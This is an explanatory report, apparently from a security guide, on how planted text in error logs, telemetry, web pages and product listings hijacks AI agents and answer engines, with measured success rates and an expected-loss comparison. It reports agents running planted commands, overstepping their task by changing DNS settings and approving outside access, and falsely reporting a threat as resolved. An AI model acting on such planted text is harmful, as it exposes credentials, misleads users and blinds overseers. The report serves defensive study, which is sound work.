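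These findings are compatible because the two instructions require different things. An agent told to ignore untrusted data must first work out which data is untrusted, and Tenet had formatted its false report to look like Sentry's guidance. The agent also still had a repair to make, and the one in the false report was the easiest. An agent told not to make repairs doesn't have to judge the text, because it only has to avoid one type of action, whatever the log contains.

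Shah's result is better documented than Tenet's, since Tenet gives no trial numbers for its failed warnings. But Llama ran the planted command in 30% of trials despite the ban, so the instruction works only when the model follows it. Taking away the tools would be more reliable. The ban also means developers have to fix errors themselves.

The wording also has to forbid changes explicitly, because a request to review something doesn't rule out changing it. In a later demonstration by Tenet, an analyst asked an agent to review some blocked web requests, and the agent changed the company's settings.

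### A false diagnosis

An agent that can only report can still report something false. Many companies now use agents to find and repair faults in running systems, which is called AIOps, or AI for IT operations. Some of these agents make the repair themselves, and others propose one to an engineer. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) shows that an outsider can influence either kind.

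Their tool, AIOpsDoom, needs no inside knowledge of the target. It first browses the public site and lists every place that accepts input. It then sends requests that are bound to fail, such as one for a page that doesn't exist, with the attacker's text in every field it can alter. Well-made software records failures together with the input that caused them, so some of this text ends up in the telemetry. The burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent. In the experiments, more than 100 errors within a minute triggered it.

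The planted text gives a cause that fits the errors the agent is investigating and a repair that would make sense if that cause were real. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking normally means that an AI system gets a good score through a shortcut its designers didn't intend. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut, a ready-made answer to the question the agent was given.

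In one attack on a test version of a social network, AIOpsDoom sent 120 requests, including attempts to follow a user whose "name" was the planted text. The application logged that no such user existed and printed the name in full. The text ended up in 29 telemetry entries. The agent checked the system's metrics and reached the web server's logs at its fifth step. The planted text there blamed the missing pages on an encryption problem and recommended an upgrade from a package source that the attacker had chosen. The agent adopted both the diagnosis and the repair.

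The agent also added the exact version of the web server, which it had found itself, not in the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents do this often. It matters for any company that relies on an engineer to approve repairs, because a correct internal detail beside the false diagnosis makes the whole proposal look better researched than it is.

The main experiment covered three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs: the untrusted package source, a downgrade to a version with known holes, and a weaker security setting. Five runs of each combination made 180 trials, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them on average. A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the team found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts it checked by hand. The agent didn't have to carry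 out the repair, so the 90% is not directly comparable with LogJack's figures for commands.

The attack didn't need much access. On the online shop, only 5.5% of AIOpsDoom's requests left planted text in the telemetry, but the attack still succeeded in 92% of trials because the agent has to read only one planted entry. The hotel booking application was the hardest target. It recorded only the web addresses of requests, and encoding them garbled the planted text, but the attack still succeeded in 82% of trials. When the agent ran on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials against the most resistant combination of agent and model.

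The team also replaced its own text with ten stock injection phrases, such as an order to disregard previous instructions. With the same delivery method and the easiest target, none of the phrases worked. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised the logs as malicious and proposed countermeasures. The gap between 0% and 90% comes entirely from the wording. It is in the same direction as the difference between commands and statements that Wei and colleagues saw on their three web pages, but much larger.

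Both models are now old. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials against an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and in 84% against GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer model detecting that the log entries made little sense. If so, even newer models would probably resist the attack better. But the study also assumed a defender unaware of the attack, and its three test applications are not a sample of real companies. Bilal and colleagues treat the study as the field's direct evidence on manipulated telemetry, with much of the other evidence coming from other kinds of agent, and do not regard the evidence as an estimate of safety in production.

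Leaving all user input out of logs would avoid the problem. Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, does something similar by replacing outsiders' text with neutral labels before the agent reads it.

### When a security agent reads the log

Security teams use similar agents to sort through alerts, and these agents read the same sort of data. Attackers have long put false entries in logs to hide their activity from human investigators. If an agent reads the logs, a planted claim that the activity was harmless or part of an authorised test might be enough to make it drop a real alert. If Nutrient is right about the label on its package's traffic, the label was an attempt at this, since it was there to reassure anyone who inspected the traffic.

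Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to AI-driven security monitoring, possibly with worse consequences, but they have not tested this. Whether a claim of innocence works probably depends on what the agent can check, such as a list of authorised tests that a company could give it. An agent that can only read the log has to judge the claim by how plausible it sounds.

The closest demonstration is Tenet's follow-up, "ghostjacking", presented at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how it works with Cloudflare, which filters and routes web traffic for its customers. An attacker sends a hostile request containing planted text. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request and records it word for word. An analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads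 the planted text, changes the customer's DNS settings (the records that direct visitors and email to the right servers) to point to the attacker, and reports the issue as resolved.

Changing DNS settings is the more dramatic harm, but the false report also matters. The analyst asked about a threat and was told it was over, so no open alert remains for anyone else to examine. An operator might not think of permission to close alerts as a power to change anything, but an attacker who controls the agent's verdict can use it to switch off part of the company's monitoring.

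Tenet reports a success rate of 9 in 10 against Claude Code. If that means ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That appears to be based on the share that use the affected products, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for the monitoring service Datadog. Like the 2,388 figure, the claim is flawed because using Cloudflare doesn't mean letting an agent change its settings.

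Tenet showed two variants. The first used Datadog, which also has keys that end up in public web pages. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys and used one to plant a false urgent alert. Claude Code ran the command in the alert and sent out cloud credentials. The second variant, on Sentry, used two agents. Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, read a false report and adopted the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. The coding agent then received the fix from Seer, a source it trusted, and ran the code. The inventory therefore has to count another agent's output as writable by anyone who can write to what that agent reads.

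In a separate laboratory test, Tenet used one AI session to devise an attack on another. The attacking session used each refusal to work out what wording the target might accept, and after enough attempts the target ran the attack. An attacker with access to the same model can do this in private before sending anything to a victim. Low success rates for fixed sets of planted text, including LogJack's, therefore probably understate what a patient attacker can achieve.

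### How newer models compare

Shah ran the LogJack trials on 9 and 10 April 2026, so they don't cover any model released since. Tenet's August result is more recent, but neither news report names the model that Claude Code was using. The closest result for named newer models comes from Pandex's test with vendors' documentation, in which Claude Opus 4.8 ran the researchers' package much less often than GPT-5 Luna and Sol did. That attack used a forgotten package name in a genuine file, so it doesn't show whether the models would recognize a false report.

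Newer models seem better at recognising crude injections, and the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests some progress on subtler ones. But the models in LogJack differed far more than those two did, with rates from 0% to 86.2% on identical records. A company that wants an agent to read its error feed will probably gain more from choosing its model carefully than from waiting for the next version of the one it has.

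## Follow a planted web page into an answer

The example company's other system is an assistant that answers staff questions from web searches. It can't run commands or change files, so an attacker who reaches it can only change what it tells people. The attacker therefore usually plants a claim on a web page. The attack works when the assistant includes that claim in an answer, and the attacker would prefer that it also cite the page.

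### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks the assistant which antivirus program to buy. Answer engines differ in detail, but most work through five steps.

1. The model rewrites the question as one or more search queries, which the employee usually doesn't see. A deep-research agent may write dozens, and they vary from run to run.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a snippet of about 25 words.
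3. The software ranks and filters the results again, sometimes fetches the full pages, and cuts the text to a length the model can handle.
4. The model writes one answer from the text that remains.
5. The model attaches links to some of the pages.

Liu, Hong and colleagues describe much the same process in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They had to study it from outside because the companies disclose little about how their products choose sources.

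*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) identifies two conditions for a planted page to affect an answer: the search engine must rank the page highly enough to return it, and the model must use its content. Partial results are common. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) distinguish answers that contain both the claim and a link to its page, answers that repeat the claim without the link, and answers that give the link without the claim. An employee who checked every citation would still miss a claim repeated without a link.

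### The hot-dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how much work this takes. He published an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It cited a South Dakota contest that never happened and ranked Germain first, followed by real reporters who had agreed to take part and some he had made up. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for it during the interview, Google's AI Overview (the generated summary above the search results) named the invented officers.

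Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the effort took about 20 minutes. Germain does not report how many times he asked or how often the chatbots answered differently, so his test demonstrates the method but does not measure its success rate.

One attempt to copy it failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her first at a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she tried to fool kept naming Germain. He suspects his claim had an advantage by then because several blog posts had repeated it, as had his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, exposing a hoax can make it easier for an answer engine to find.

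### Why a question with few sources is easy to capture

Almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, and Gizmodo notes that Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line. The topic is an example of what researchers call a data void, a set of search terms for which few or no pages exist.

Both conditions for a successful attack are easier to meet in a void. A search engine ranks pages against one another, so a page with no competitors comes first, and the model then receives one account and nothing that contradicts it. Guerra and colleagues add that the void is harder for the user to notice in a generated answer. Ordinary search results would show that the only sources are an obscure blog and a forum, but a fluent paragraph hides this.

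Guerra and colleagues measured the effect on live products by inventing 56 harmless false claims, such as one that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and publishing one web page for each. They put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in the answer in 31% of all combinations, nearly always with both a citation and the page's content.

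The success rate depended heavily on where the page was hosted. The team put 20 pages on a website more than six years old, 21 on new, free sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to find. The first 41 pages had a success rate of 42.3%. That accounts for the full 31% rate across all 56 pages, so the other 15 seem never to have appeared. An attacker can easily avoid this by submitting pages to Google for free.

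Sceptical questions gave little protection. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect, such as halving the planted content's odds of success, but not a small one. The engines attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. Telling staff to ask careful questions will probably not protect a company much.

The 31% applies only to people who already use the attacker's terms, such as someone who asks about a nonexistent supplement by name, and not to someone who asks which supplements are safe. The attacker must first get the name in front of people, for example by praising the supplement in a parents' forum and urging others to look it up. The study assumes that this has happened.

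Liu and colleagues compared topics with different amounts of competition. They published 27 articles on nine public platforms and queried ten AI search products, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and several Chinese services, for seven days. Each article contained distinctive phrases so the team could recognise its content in answers. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% contained one of the phrases. The table shows how the rates differed by topic, counting only answers from the day a product first cited the planted material.

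| Topic of the planted articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion in an existing debate | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These rates leave out engines that never cited the articles, so they overstate the attack's success. The comparison between topics is more useful. Both the concept and the product were invented, but planted phrases about the product seldom got into answers. The questions about the product were requests for comparisons and buying advice, so the engines probably found plenty of material on real alternatives. If so, an invented name leaves engines without competing sources only when the question is about that name.

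The products also differed widely. ChatGPT cited the invented concept in 35% of the counted answers and repeated a planted phrase in 10%. Perplexity cited it in 37% and never repeated a planted phrase. DeepSeek did neither for any topic.

### Adding a sentence to a page that already ranks

Most questions worth manipulating already have many answers online. An attacker who wants to influence answers about antivirus software can add text to an established page instead of competing with it.

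The opportunity exists because answer engines cite some sites far more often than others. In a separate count of 17,211 citations, Liu and colleagues found that each product's 20 favourite sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. They tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms behind frequently cited sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. Reddit, the most cited site on Google's AI search and on Grok, was harder to post on than most because new accounts face reputation requirements and moderators delete many posts.

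Zhang and colleagues, who invented the Austin restaurant described earlier, call their version of the attack WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. They wrote a large catalogue of questions and sampled 176 of them in 11 clusters, each a set of differently worded questions on one topic, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service. They ran the questions through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which used Google results for searches and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the reports.

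Before changing anything, the team recorded which pages the agents found. User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages for Co-STORM, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink, and more than half of it came from Reddit. The agents also kept returning to the same pages. The team measured this as recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions in the cluster for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions in the cluster

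OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster of product comparisons. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 clusters had a user-generated page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. An attacker therefore doesn't need to guess how a user will phrase a question or what queries the agent will write.

To test the attack without misleading anyone, the team intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. If the results included the cluster's most frequently retrieved user-generated page, the software added about 13 words praising a made-up product or business to that page's snippet. Otherwise, it added nothing.

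A report never named the fictitious product unless the altered page had reached the agent. The chance of a mention is therefore the product of two numbers:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

Co-STORM was exposed to the altered snippet on 60.6% of questions, and it named the fictitious product in 50.6% of those cases. About 31% of all questions therefore ended in a report that named the product (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). The last column of the table shows the result when the team altered three pages per cluster instead of one.

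| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall | Mention overall, three pages altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

Exposure depends mostly on search results and on how many pages the attacker has altered. The chance of a mention after exposure depends on the agent's software, its model and the planted text. A better model might lower that chance, but it would do little to reduce exposure unless it also searched differently.

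The formula also helps correct for the experiment's most generous assumption, that the planted sentence always appears in the snippet. A real search engine shows only about 25 words of a long Reddit thread and may well leave out a new comment. If it showed the comment one time in five, Co-STORM's rate would fall from 30.7% to about 6%.

Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection with another experiment, in which they gave the agents complete Reddit threads from an archive and put about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet the chance of a mention after exposure was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make by default, so the result applies better to products that can read whole threads.

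### What changes the odds

The team varied the length of the planted text on the Xfinity cluster. With about eight words, Co-STORM took the altered page into its notes every time but named the fictitious service in only 15% of the reports that followed exposure. The rate rose to 72% with 13 words and 100% with 21. STORM's rates at the same lengths were 43%, 67% and 89%. OmniThink's moved between 25% and 50% without a clear pattern, probably because it first selects the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing, and extra length doesn't help a passage it never selects.

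These figures are rough. In the main experiment, Co-STORM's rate on the same cluster was 41% with text of about the same length, so either the wording matters a lot or there were too few runs to estimate the rate precisely. Still, the broad finding that one ordinary sentence is enough and a fragment often isn't is plausible.

The attack's success also depended on the topic. After exposure, Co-STORM recommended a fictitious roadside-assistance company in 67% of its reports, and STORM did so in all of its reports. For a fictitious cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and 0% for STORM. Zhang and colleagues guess that the models are more cautious about recommending an unknown investment. For weight-loss supplements, the attack never began because the agents rarely retrieved the same user-generated page twice.

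After an early version of the work became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said that people were already planting recommendations there. The researchers later returned to supplements with a different set of 460 questions from communities that discuss such substances, many of them unapproved, and simulated an attempt to promote a compound that didn't exist. The altered text reached Co-STORM for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the compound.

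Dividing 46 by 99 gives a 46.5% chance of a mention after exposure, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. Nearly all of the drop from 30.7% to 10% therefore came from lower exposure, because the questions were more varied and the same pages came up less often. One report in ten is still worrying when the reader may swallow the product.

### How far the WARP results carry over

Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial product because that would have meant posting false recommendations on the live web. Instead, they put the 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research and counted the sources in the reports. User-generated content accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question in a cluster, including a video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited 19 times.

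Gemini therefore relies on editable pages in the way WARP exploits, but the count doesn't show whether Gemini would repeat a planted sentence. OpenAI's low count is encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might discount a restaurant that only one commenter mentions. The team chose topics where it expected user-generated content to be common, so the rates don't describe web questions in general. It chose which pages to alter by watching the agents' searches, while an outsider would have to estimate those pages from search engine results. Moderators might delete a planted comment before any agent read it.

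The attack could have been stronger. The team always put the planted text last on the page and did nothing to move it up, whereas a real attacker could buy votes for a comment. Simple filters would not have helped much, since every one the team tried either failed to stop the attack or harmed the reports.

The live tests are the better guide to commercial products. Liu and colleagues found planted phrases in 7.5% of answers over a week, a much lower rate than WARP's, although they published new articles instead of altering established pages.

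### When planted pages choose the next question

A deep-research agent reads its first results before it decides what to look up next, so planted text can influence the research plan as well as the final report. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, and a mixture of OpenAI models.

In one of their examples, the user asks about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents argue that the mainstream approach has failed and that a fringe method called sonofusion is taking over. The agent reads them among its first results and adds sonofusion to its list of sub-questions. Searches on that sub-question then return more planted documents.

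FORGE makes the documents persuasive by giving each one an argument that leads from an uncontroversial premise to a false conclusion. It also makes each document build on the conclusions of the others, so that five documents by one author look like several sources that agree.

The team measured contamination by extracting 30 claims from each report and having another model judge which of them matched the planted ones. The score is the share of claims that matched, with more weight on claims that shape a reader's view of the whole subject than on single facts. Across 25 questions, with five planted documents competing against real search results, the average score was 26.4%. Comparisons of methods were the least vulnerable, at 14.2%. Questions about future trends were the most vulnerable, at 35.1%, because the agent has little firm evidence about the future to weigh against a confident planted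 story.

An experiment that swapped research plans between runs suggests that planted documents do damage by shaping the plan, which is a list of sub-questions. When the agent used the sub-questions from a run with one planted document, the score was 14.1% whether the search results contained one planted document or five. When it used the sub-questions from a run with five planted documents, the score rose to 22.8% with one in the search results and 29.5% with five. The extra documents in the search results did little unless the agent was already asking the questions they answered.

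Root Query Anchoring defends against the attack by putting the user's original question back into the prompt whenever the agent draws findings from a source or writes new sub-questions. On a subset of ten questions, it cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%, while three defences borrowed from earlier work cut it to between 23.9% and 29.3%. Root Query Anchoring also raised a standard measure of report quality from 0.50 to 0.62, presumably because the agent strayed off topic less.

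A company that builds its own research agent could add anchoring cheaply, and the better reports would justify it even if nobody attacked. But nearly half of the contamination remained, and the test covered only ten questions. Anchoring also wouldn't exclude documents that an attacker wrote to match the original question closely. The simulation ignored site reputation and spam filtering, so Pan and colleagues regard their scores for the attack as an upper bound.

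### One-sided evidence without false claims

Someone who controls which pages an agent sees may not need to write anything false. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, studied feeds of ordinary opinions with too many from one side.

Usman, an independent researcher, used a pool of 100 machine-written posts about remote work, balanced by stance and by how heated they were. A small model, Llama 3.2-3B, read 50 of them and recommended a policy for a company. After reading a balanced set or a mostly pro-remote one, it recommended remote-first work in all 50 trials. When 40 posts favoured the office and ten were neutral, it recommended hybrid work in 34 of 50 trials. Rearranging the same posts made no significant difference, so the change came from which posts the model read.

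By contrast, Gemma 4 recommended hybrid work every time, whatever it read. Three versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex showed no statistically significant shift on any of six workplace decisions after reading 45 documents that favored one side. This result is reassuring about the larger systems, though the study covers only one subject and uses synthetic posts.

Warning the model didn't reliably help. Usman told seven open models that an untrusted system had picked the documents and might have favoured one viewpoint, but this didn't give them the evidence the documents left out. On a scale where the largest possible shift is 2, the one-sided documents had moved the models by between about 0.1 and 1.0, and the warning reduced this by an average of 0.025.

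Usman also proposes a quick check. An operator shows the model five documents from one side, then five from the other, and sees whether its decision changes. On three held-out models, this test flagged nine combinations of model and decision, and longer one-sided feeds shifted all nine. It missed four others that longer feeds also shifted. Failing the check is therefore a good reason to distrust a model with one-sided evidence, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable.

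### Paid placement

Companies already pay to influence AI answers, a practice known as generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as writing clear pages with statistics and sources, but the same methods also work for false claims.

Liu and colleagues bought the service as a test. For $14, a vendor published 13 public posts on five platforms in 28 minutes, all about a research topic the team had invented. Within an hour, one AI search product cited one of the posts and repeated details that had not appeared in any answer before the purchase. The test shows that an attacker needs no technical skill, but one purchase can't establish how often vendors succeed, and an invented topic is the easiest kind to promote.

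Evidence on real products comes mostly from journalists and the people affected. Germain told Scientific American that he had found examples in health and personal finance, including reviews of a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online. He also cited a study of searches for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked its own product first. The 44% measures how easily sellers get into answers, but it doesn't measure deception, because such a post can be biased without being false. Google has since clarified that its spam rules cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

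A subtler form of advertising is so far only an experiment. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, imagined a seller whose product description states that the product contains no "blizyester", a substance that doesn't exist. An AI shopping assistant looks the word up and finds pages, planted by the seller, that link blizyester to dementia. To protect the user, it gives a lower rating to every competitor whose description lacks the disclaimer. The listing contains no false statement and breaks no marketplace rule, and neither it nor the planted pages contain instructions to the assistant.

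The researchers gave models lists of seven cosmetics, supplements, jobs or rental homes and checked how often the seller's item reached the top two. When the search tool returned the scare story, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the item higher in most categories, while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly ranked it the same or lower. Among each company's models, the stronger one was more likely to look up the unknown word, so buying a better model may increase exposure to this trick.

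Davidson and colleagues supplied the search result themselves, so they didn't test whether planted pages would rank. The results from Guerra and colleagues suggest that such pages often would, because an invented word is a data void, a search term with few or no existing results.

### Errors without an attacker

Answer engines also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke written before the system existed. An operator who measures how often an assistant repeats planted claims also needs to know its ordinary error rate to tell how much harm the attacker adds.

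No single error rate covers all answer engines, because the rate depends on the product, the questions and the definition of an error. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares the claims in Google's summaries with the pages they cite. Pages can change between when Google writes a summary and when a researcher checks it, so the study excludes claims about things like school closures and whether an app is working. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial AI search products often gave citations that didn't support the text.

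Checks of this type measure whether an answer matches its source, so they can't detect a claim planted in that source. A chatbot that repeated the ranking on Germain's web page would have scored as accurate. To catch the false claim, a grader would have had to know that the contest never took place, or look for a second source that didn't derive from his page.

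## Compare the blast radius of the two

The example company's coding agent and its staff assistant both read strangers' text. To decide which one needs attention first, the company can make a rough estimate by multiplying five numbers:

expected loss = requests × chance of exposure × chance the system acts on the item or repeats it × chance the effect goes through × loss each time

Requests are the questions or tasks that people give the system while the planted item is in place. The chance that the effect goes through depends on everything between the model's output and the harm, such as an employee who decides whether to buy a recommended product, a developer who must approve a command, or a firewall that blocks a connection.

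The estimate assumes that somebody has already planted an item. Nobody knows how likely that is for a particular company, so the estimate is useful for comparing two systems but is a very poor forecast of next year's losses.

Four other properties of an attack matter, and each one changes a number in the estimate:

- A longer time to discovery raises the number of requests. Zhang and colleagues mention an extreme case from Chinese Wikipedia, where one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history and nobody caught them for more than a decade.
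- Persistence means that the effect outlasts the session in which the model read the item, so one exposure can do harm several times.
- Onward spread adds victims who never used the system. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) points out that a malicious page can also affect other agents that work from the first agent's summaries or take on parts of its task.
- Reversibility changes the loss. A company can replace a stolen password the same day, but it can't take back a copied customer database.

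### The planted recommendation

When Zhang and colleagues simulated an attack on questions about supplements, 10% of the reports named a compound that didn't exist. If a public answer engine received 10,000 such questions and failed at the same rate, about 1,000 of its reports would name the compound. Readers would still decide whether to take it. If one in a hundred did, which is a guess, ten people would take whatever the attacker sold under that name.

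The example company won't ask 10,000 questions about supplements, so this estimate assumes that 100 employees each ask the assistant two questions per working day, and that a planted comment recommending worthless software stays up for six months, or 125 working days. That makes 25,000 questions. If one in 250 is about the type of software the attacker is promoting, 100 questions are relevant to the attack. Counting all 25,000 would overstate the result by a factor of 250.

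At the supplement study's rates, the 100 questions lead to 21.5 exposures and ten answers that name the software. If one of those ten answers leads to a purchase that wastes $1,000, the expected loss is $1,000. The study tested a research agent with a small 2024 model, so the rates for the company's own assistant could be several times higher or lower.

An average like this can hide a rare, much worse outcome. If one purchase in a hundred brings in malware that costs the company $200,000 to clean up, that adds $2,000 to the expected loss, twice the wasted money.

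### The false error report

Assume each of the company's 20 developers asks the coding agent to check the error feed once a week, a false report stays in the feed for one week, and a quarter of the requests return it. The agent then reads the report in five sessions. Assume also that the effect has a 50% chance of getting past approval prompts and network rules, and that a successful attack costs $200,000 for the investigation, new credentials and customer notices.

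Multiplying the five numbers would overstate the loss here. Ten misleading answers can lead to ten separate purchases, but an attacker who steals the same access keys twice gains little from the second theft. The company therefore needs the chance of at least one success. If every session has the same chance p of going wrong, and the sessions are independent, the chance that all n sessions go well is (1−p)^n. It follows that:

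chance of at least one success in n sessions = 1 − (1−p)^n

With p at 8.8%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *LogJack*, five sessions give a 37% chance of at least one success. With p at 85%, Tenet's reported rate, the chance is over 99.9%. The 50% chance of getting past the company's controls applies only once, because a firewall rule will usually stop all five attempts or none of them.

| | Staff assistant | Coding agent |
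|---|---|---|
| Relevant requests | 100 in six months (assumed) | 20 in one week (assumed) |
| Chance of exposure | 21.5% (measured on another agent) | 25% (assumed) |
| Chance it repeats or acts on the item | 46.5% (measured on another agent) | 8.8% or 85% (from two different tests) |
| Chance the effect goes through | 10% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Loss | $1,000 per purchase (assumed) | $200,000, counted once (assumed) |
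| Expected loss | $1,000 | $37,000 or $100,000 |

The false error report comes out 37 to 100 times as costly, but that ratio depends heavily on the assumed losses, which differ by a factor of 200. The company should replace those assumptions first by listing what the developers' credentials can open and what it would cost if a stranger had them.

The 8.8% rate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.9% to 14.2%, which gives a 22% to 54% chance over five sessions. None of the commands behind Opus's 8.8% would have started an attacker's program, and some would cost much less than $200,000.

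### Why the sessions are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every session has the same independent chance of compromise, which isn't true of real sessions. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one planted record in all five trials and obeyed another in all five. Its average success rate for the attacker was 50%, which the formula converts to a 97% chance of at least one success in five sessions. But a company would probably have stayed safe in every session if it had received the first record, and been compromised in the first session if it had received the second. Someone who didn't know which record was coming should have put the chance of at least one success at about 50%.

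The formula overstates what an attacker gains by leaving one text in place when some texts almost always work and others almost never do. If Opus's 8.8% came entirely from texts that work every time, the risk from one text would stay at 8.8% however many sessions read it. The true figure for one repeated text is between 8.8% and 37%.

An attacker who sends five different texts gets closer to the formula's result, and one who learns from each refusal can exceed it. But if a developer's agent flags the report the first time, as Nutrient's did, the developer can end the series by deleting the report before anyone else's agent reads it.

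The dependence also makes losses cluster. All 20 developers probably use the same model with similar settings, so a text that fools one agent will probably fool most of them. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that one false report took over every coding agent at a Fortune 100 company. That account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the agents being nearly identical.

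### Does one mislead many and the other harm few?

The estimates suggest that a planted web page misleads many people slightly, while a false error report harms a few people badly. This contrast describes the example company's two current systems reasonably well, but it is a poor rule for other companies.

A false error report can reach many victims because the same text can be used against every company that uses the same error tracker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, an attacker could send one finished payload to thousands of projects at once. The attacker can also collect the public keys in bulk by searching GitHub or an index of web pages. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. If one in ten has an agent that reads the feed and can run commands, and the 37% and 50% chances from the example apply to each, about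 44 companies would lose credentials after one afternoon of work by the attacker. Since the outcomes all depend on the same text, the real number would probably be much higher or close to zero.

The harm could then spread to those companies' customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet warned that an attacker could steal credentials for CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that build and deliver a company's code. Someone with those credentials may be able to change the software the company releases.

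A web answer can also do severe harm to one person. The ten people who take the invented supplement may suffer more than any company that has to replace its access keys, and deleting the Reddit comment would not undo the poisoning. An employee who moves the company's spare cash into a recommended cryptocurrency could easily lose $200,000, and such transfers are usually final.

A coding agent that can only read logs can do little worse than report a false diagnosis. Its risk is therefore much like the staff assistant's, except that fewer people read its answers.

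### A logged-in browser

Suppose the company replaces its staff assistant with a browser agent, which clicks, types and submits forms in the employee's browser. The agent can then access whatever the employee has logged in to. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that, without proper isolation, attackers can use such agents to compromise any data or service the browser can reach.

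Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested what one page can do to agents of this kind. The agents ran on an open-source browser framework with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In one scenario, a support engineer asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. Somebody has added a two-sentence note to the page, which claims that an access review is holding up the work and tells the reader to choose the default positive option. The rest follows without the engineer:

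1. The agent follows the note's link to a consent screen, where an outside program is requesting access to the company's billing workspace.
2. The agent presses the approval button.
3. The agent writes the summary and mentions the approval as progress.

In another scenario, the user asks the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and the page supplies the address of an outside server. The agent registers that address, and the service then sends the account's billing events there.

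The attack succeeded in all 73 runs without a defence. None of 92 runs did anything similar when a harmless note replaced the planted one. Hossen also told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise access, but seven of ten attacks on the consent screen still succeeded. The access outlasts the session and ends only when somebody notices the line in the summary, or finds the unfamiliar program in the account's settings, and revokes the access.

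A real attack would fail more often. Hossen ran the test on a private server that required no login or second confirmation, and some real services ask for a password before granting access. The runs also used only two planted notes, so the 73 successes are strong evidence about those notes but weaker evidence about others.

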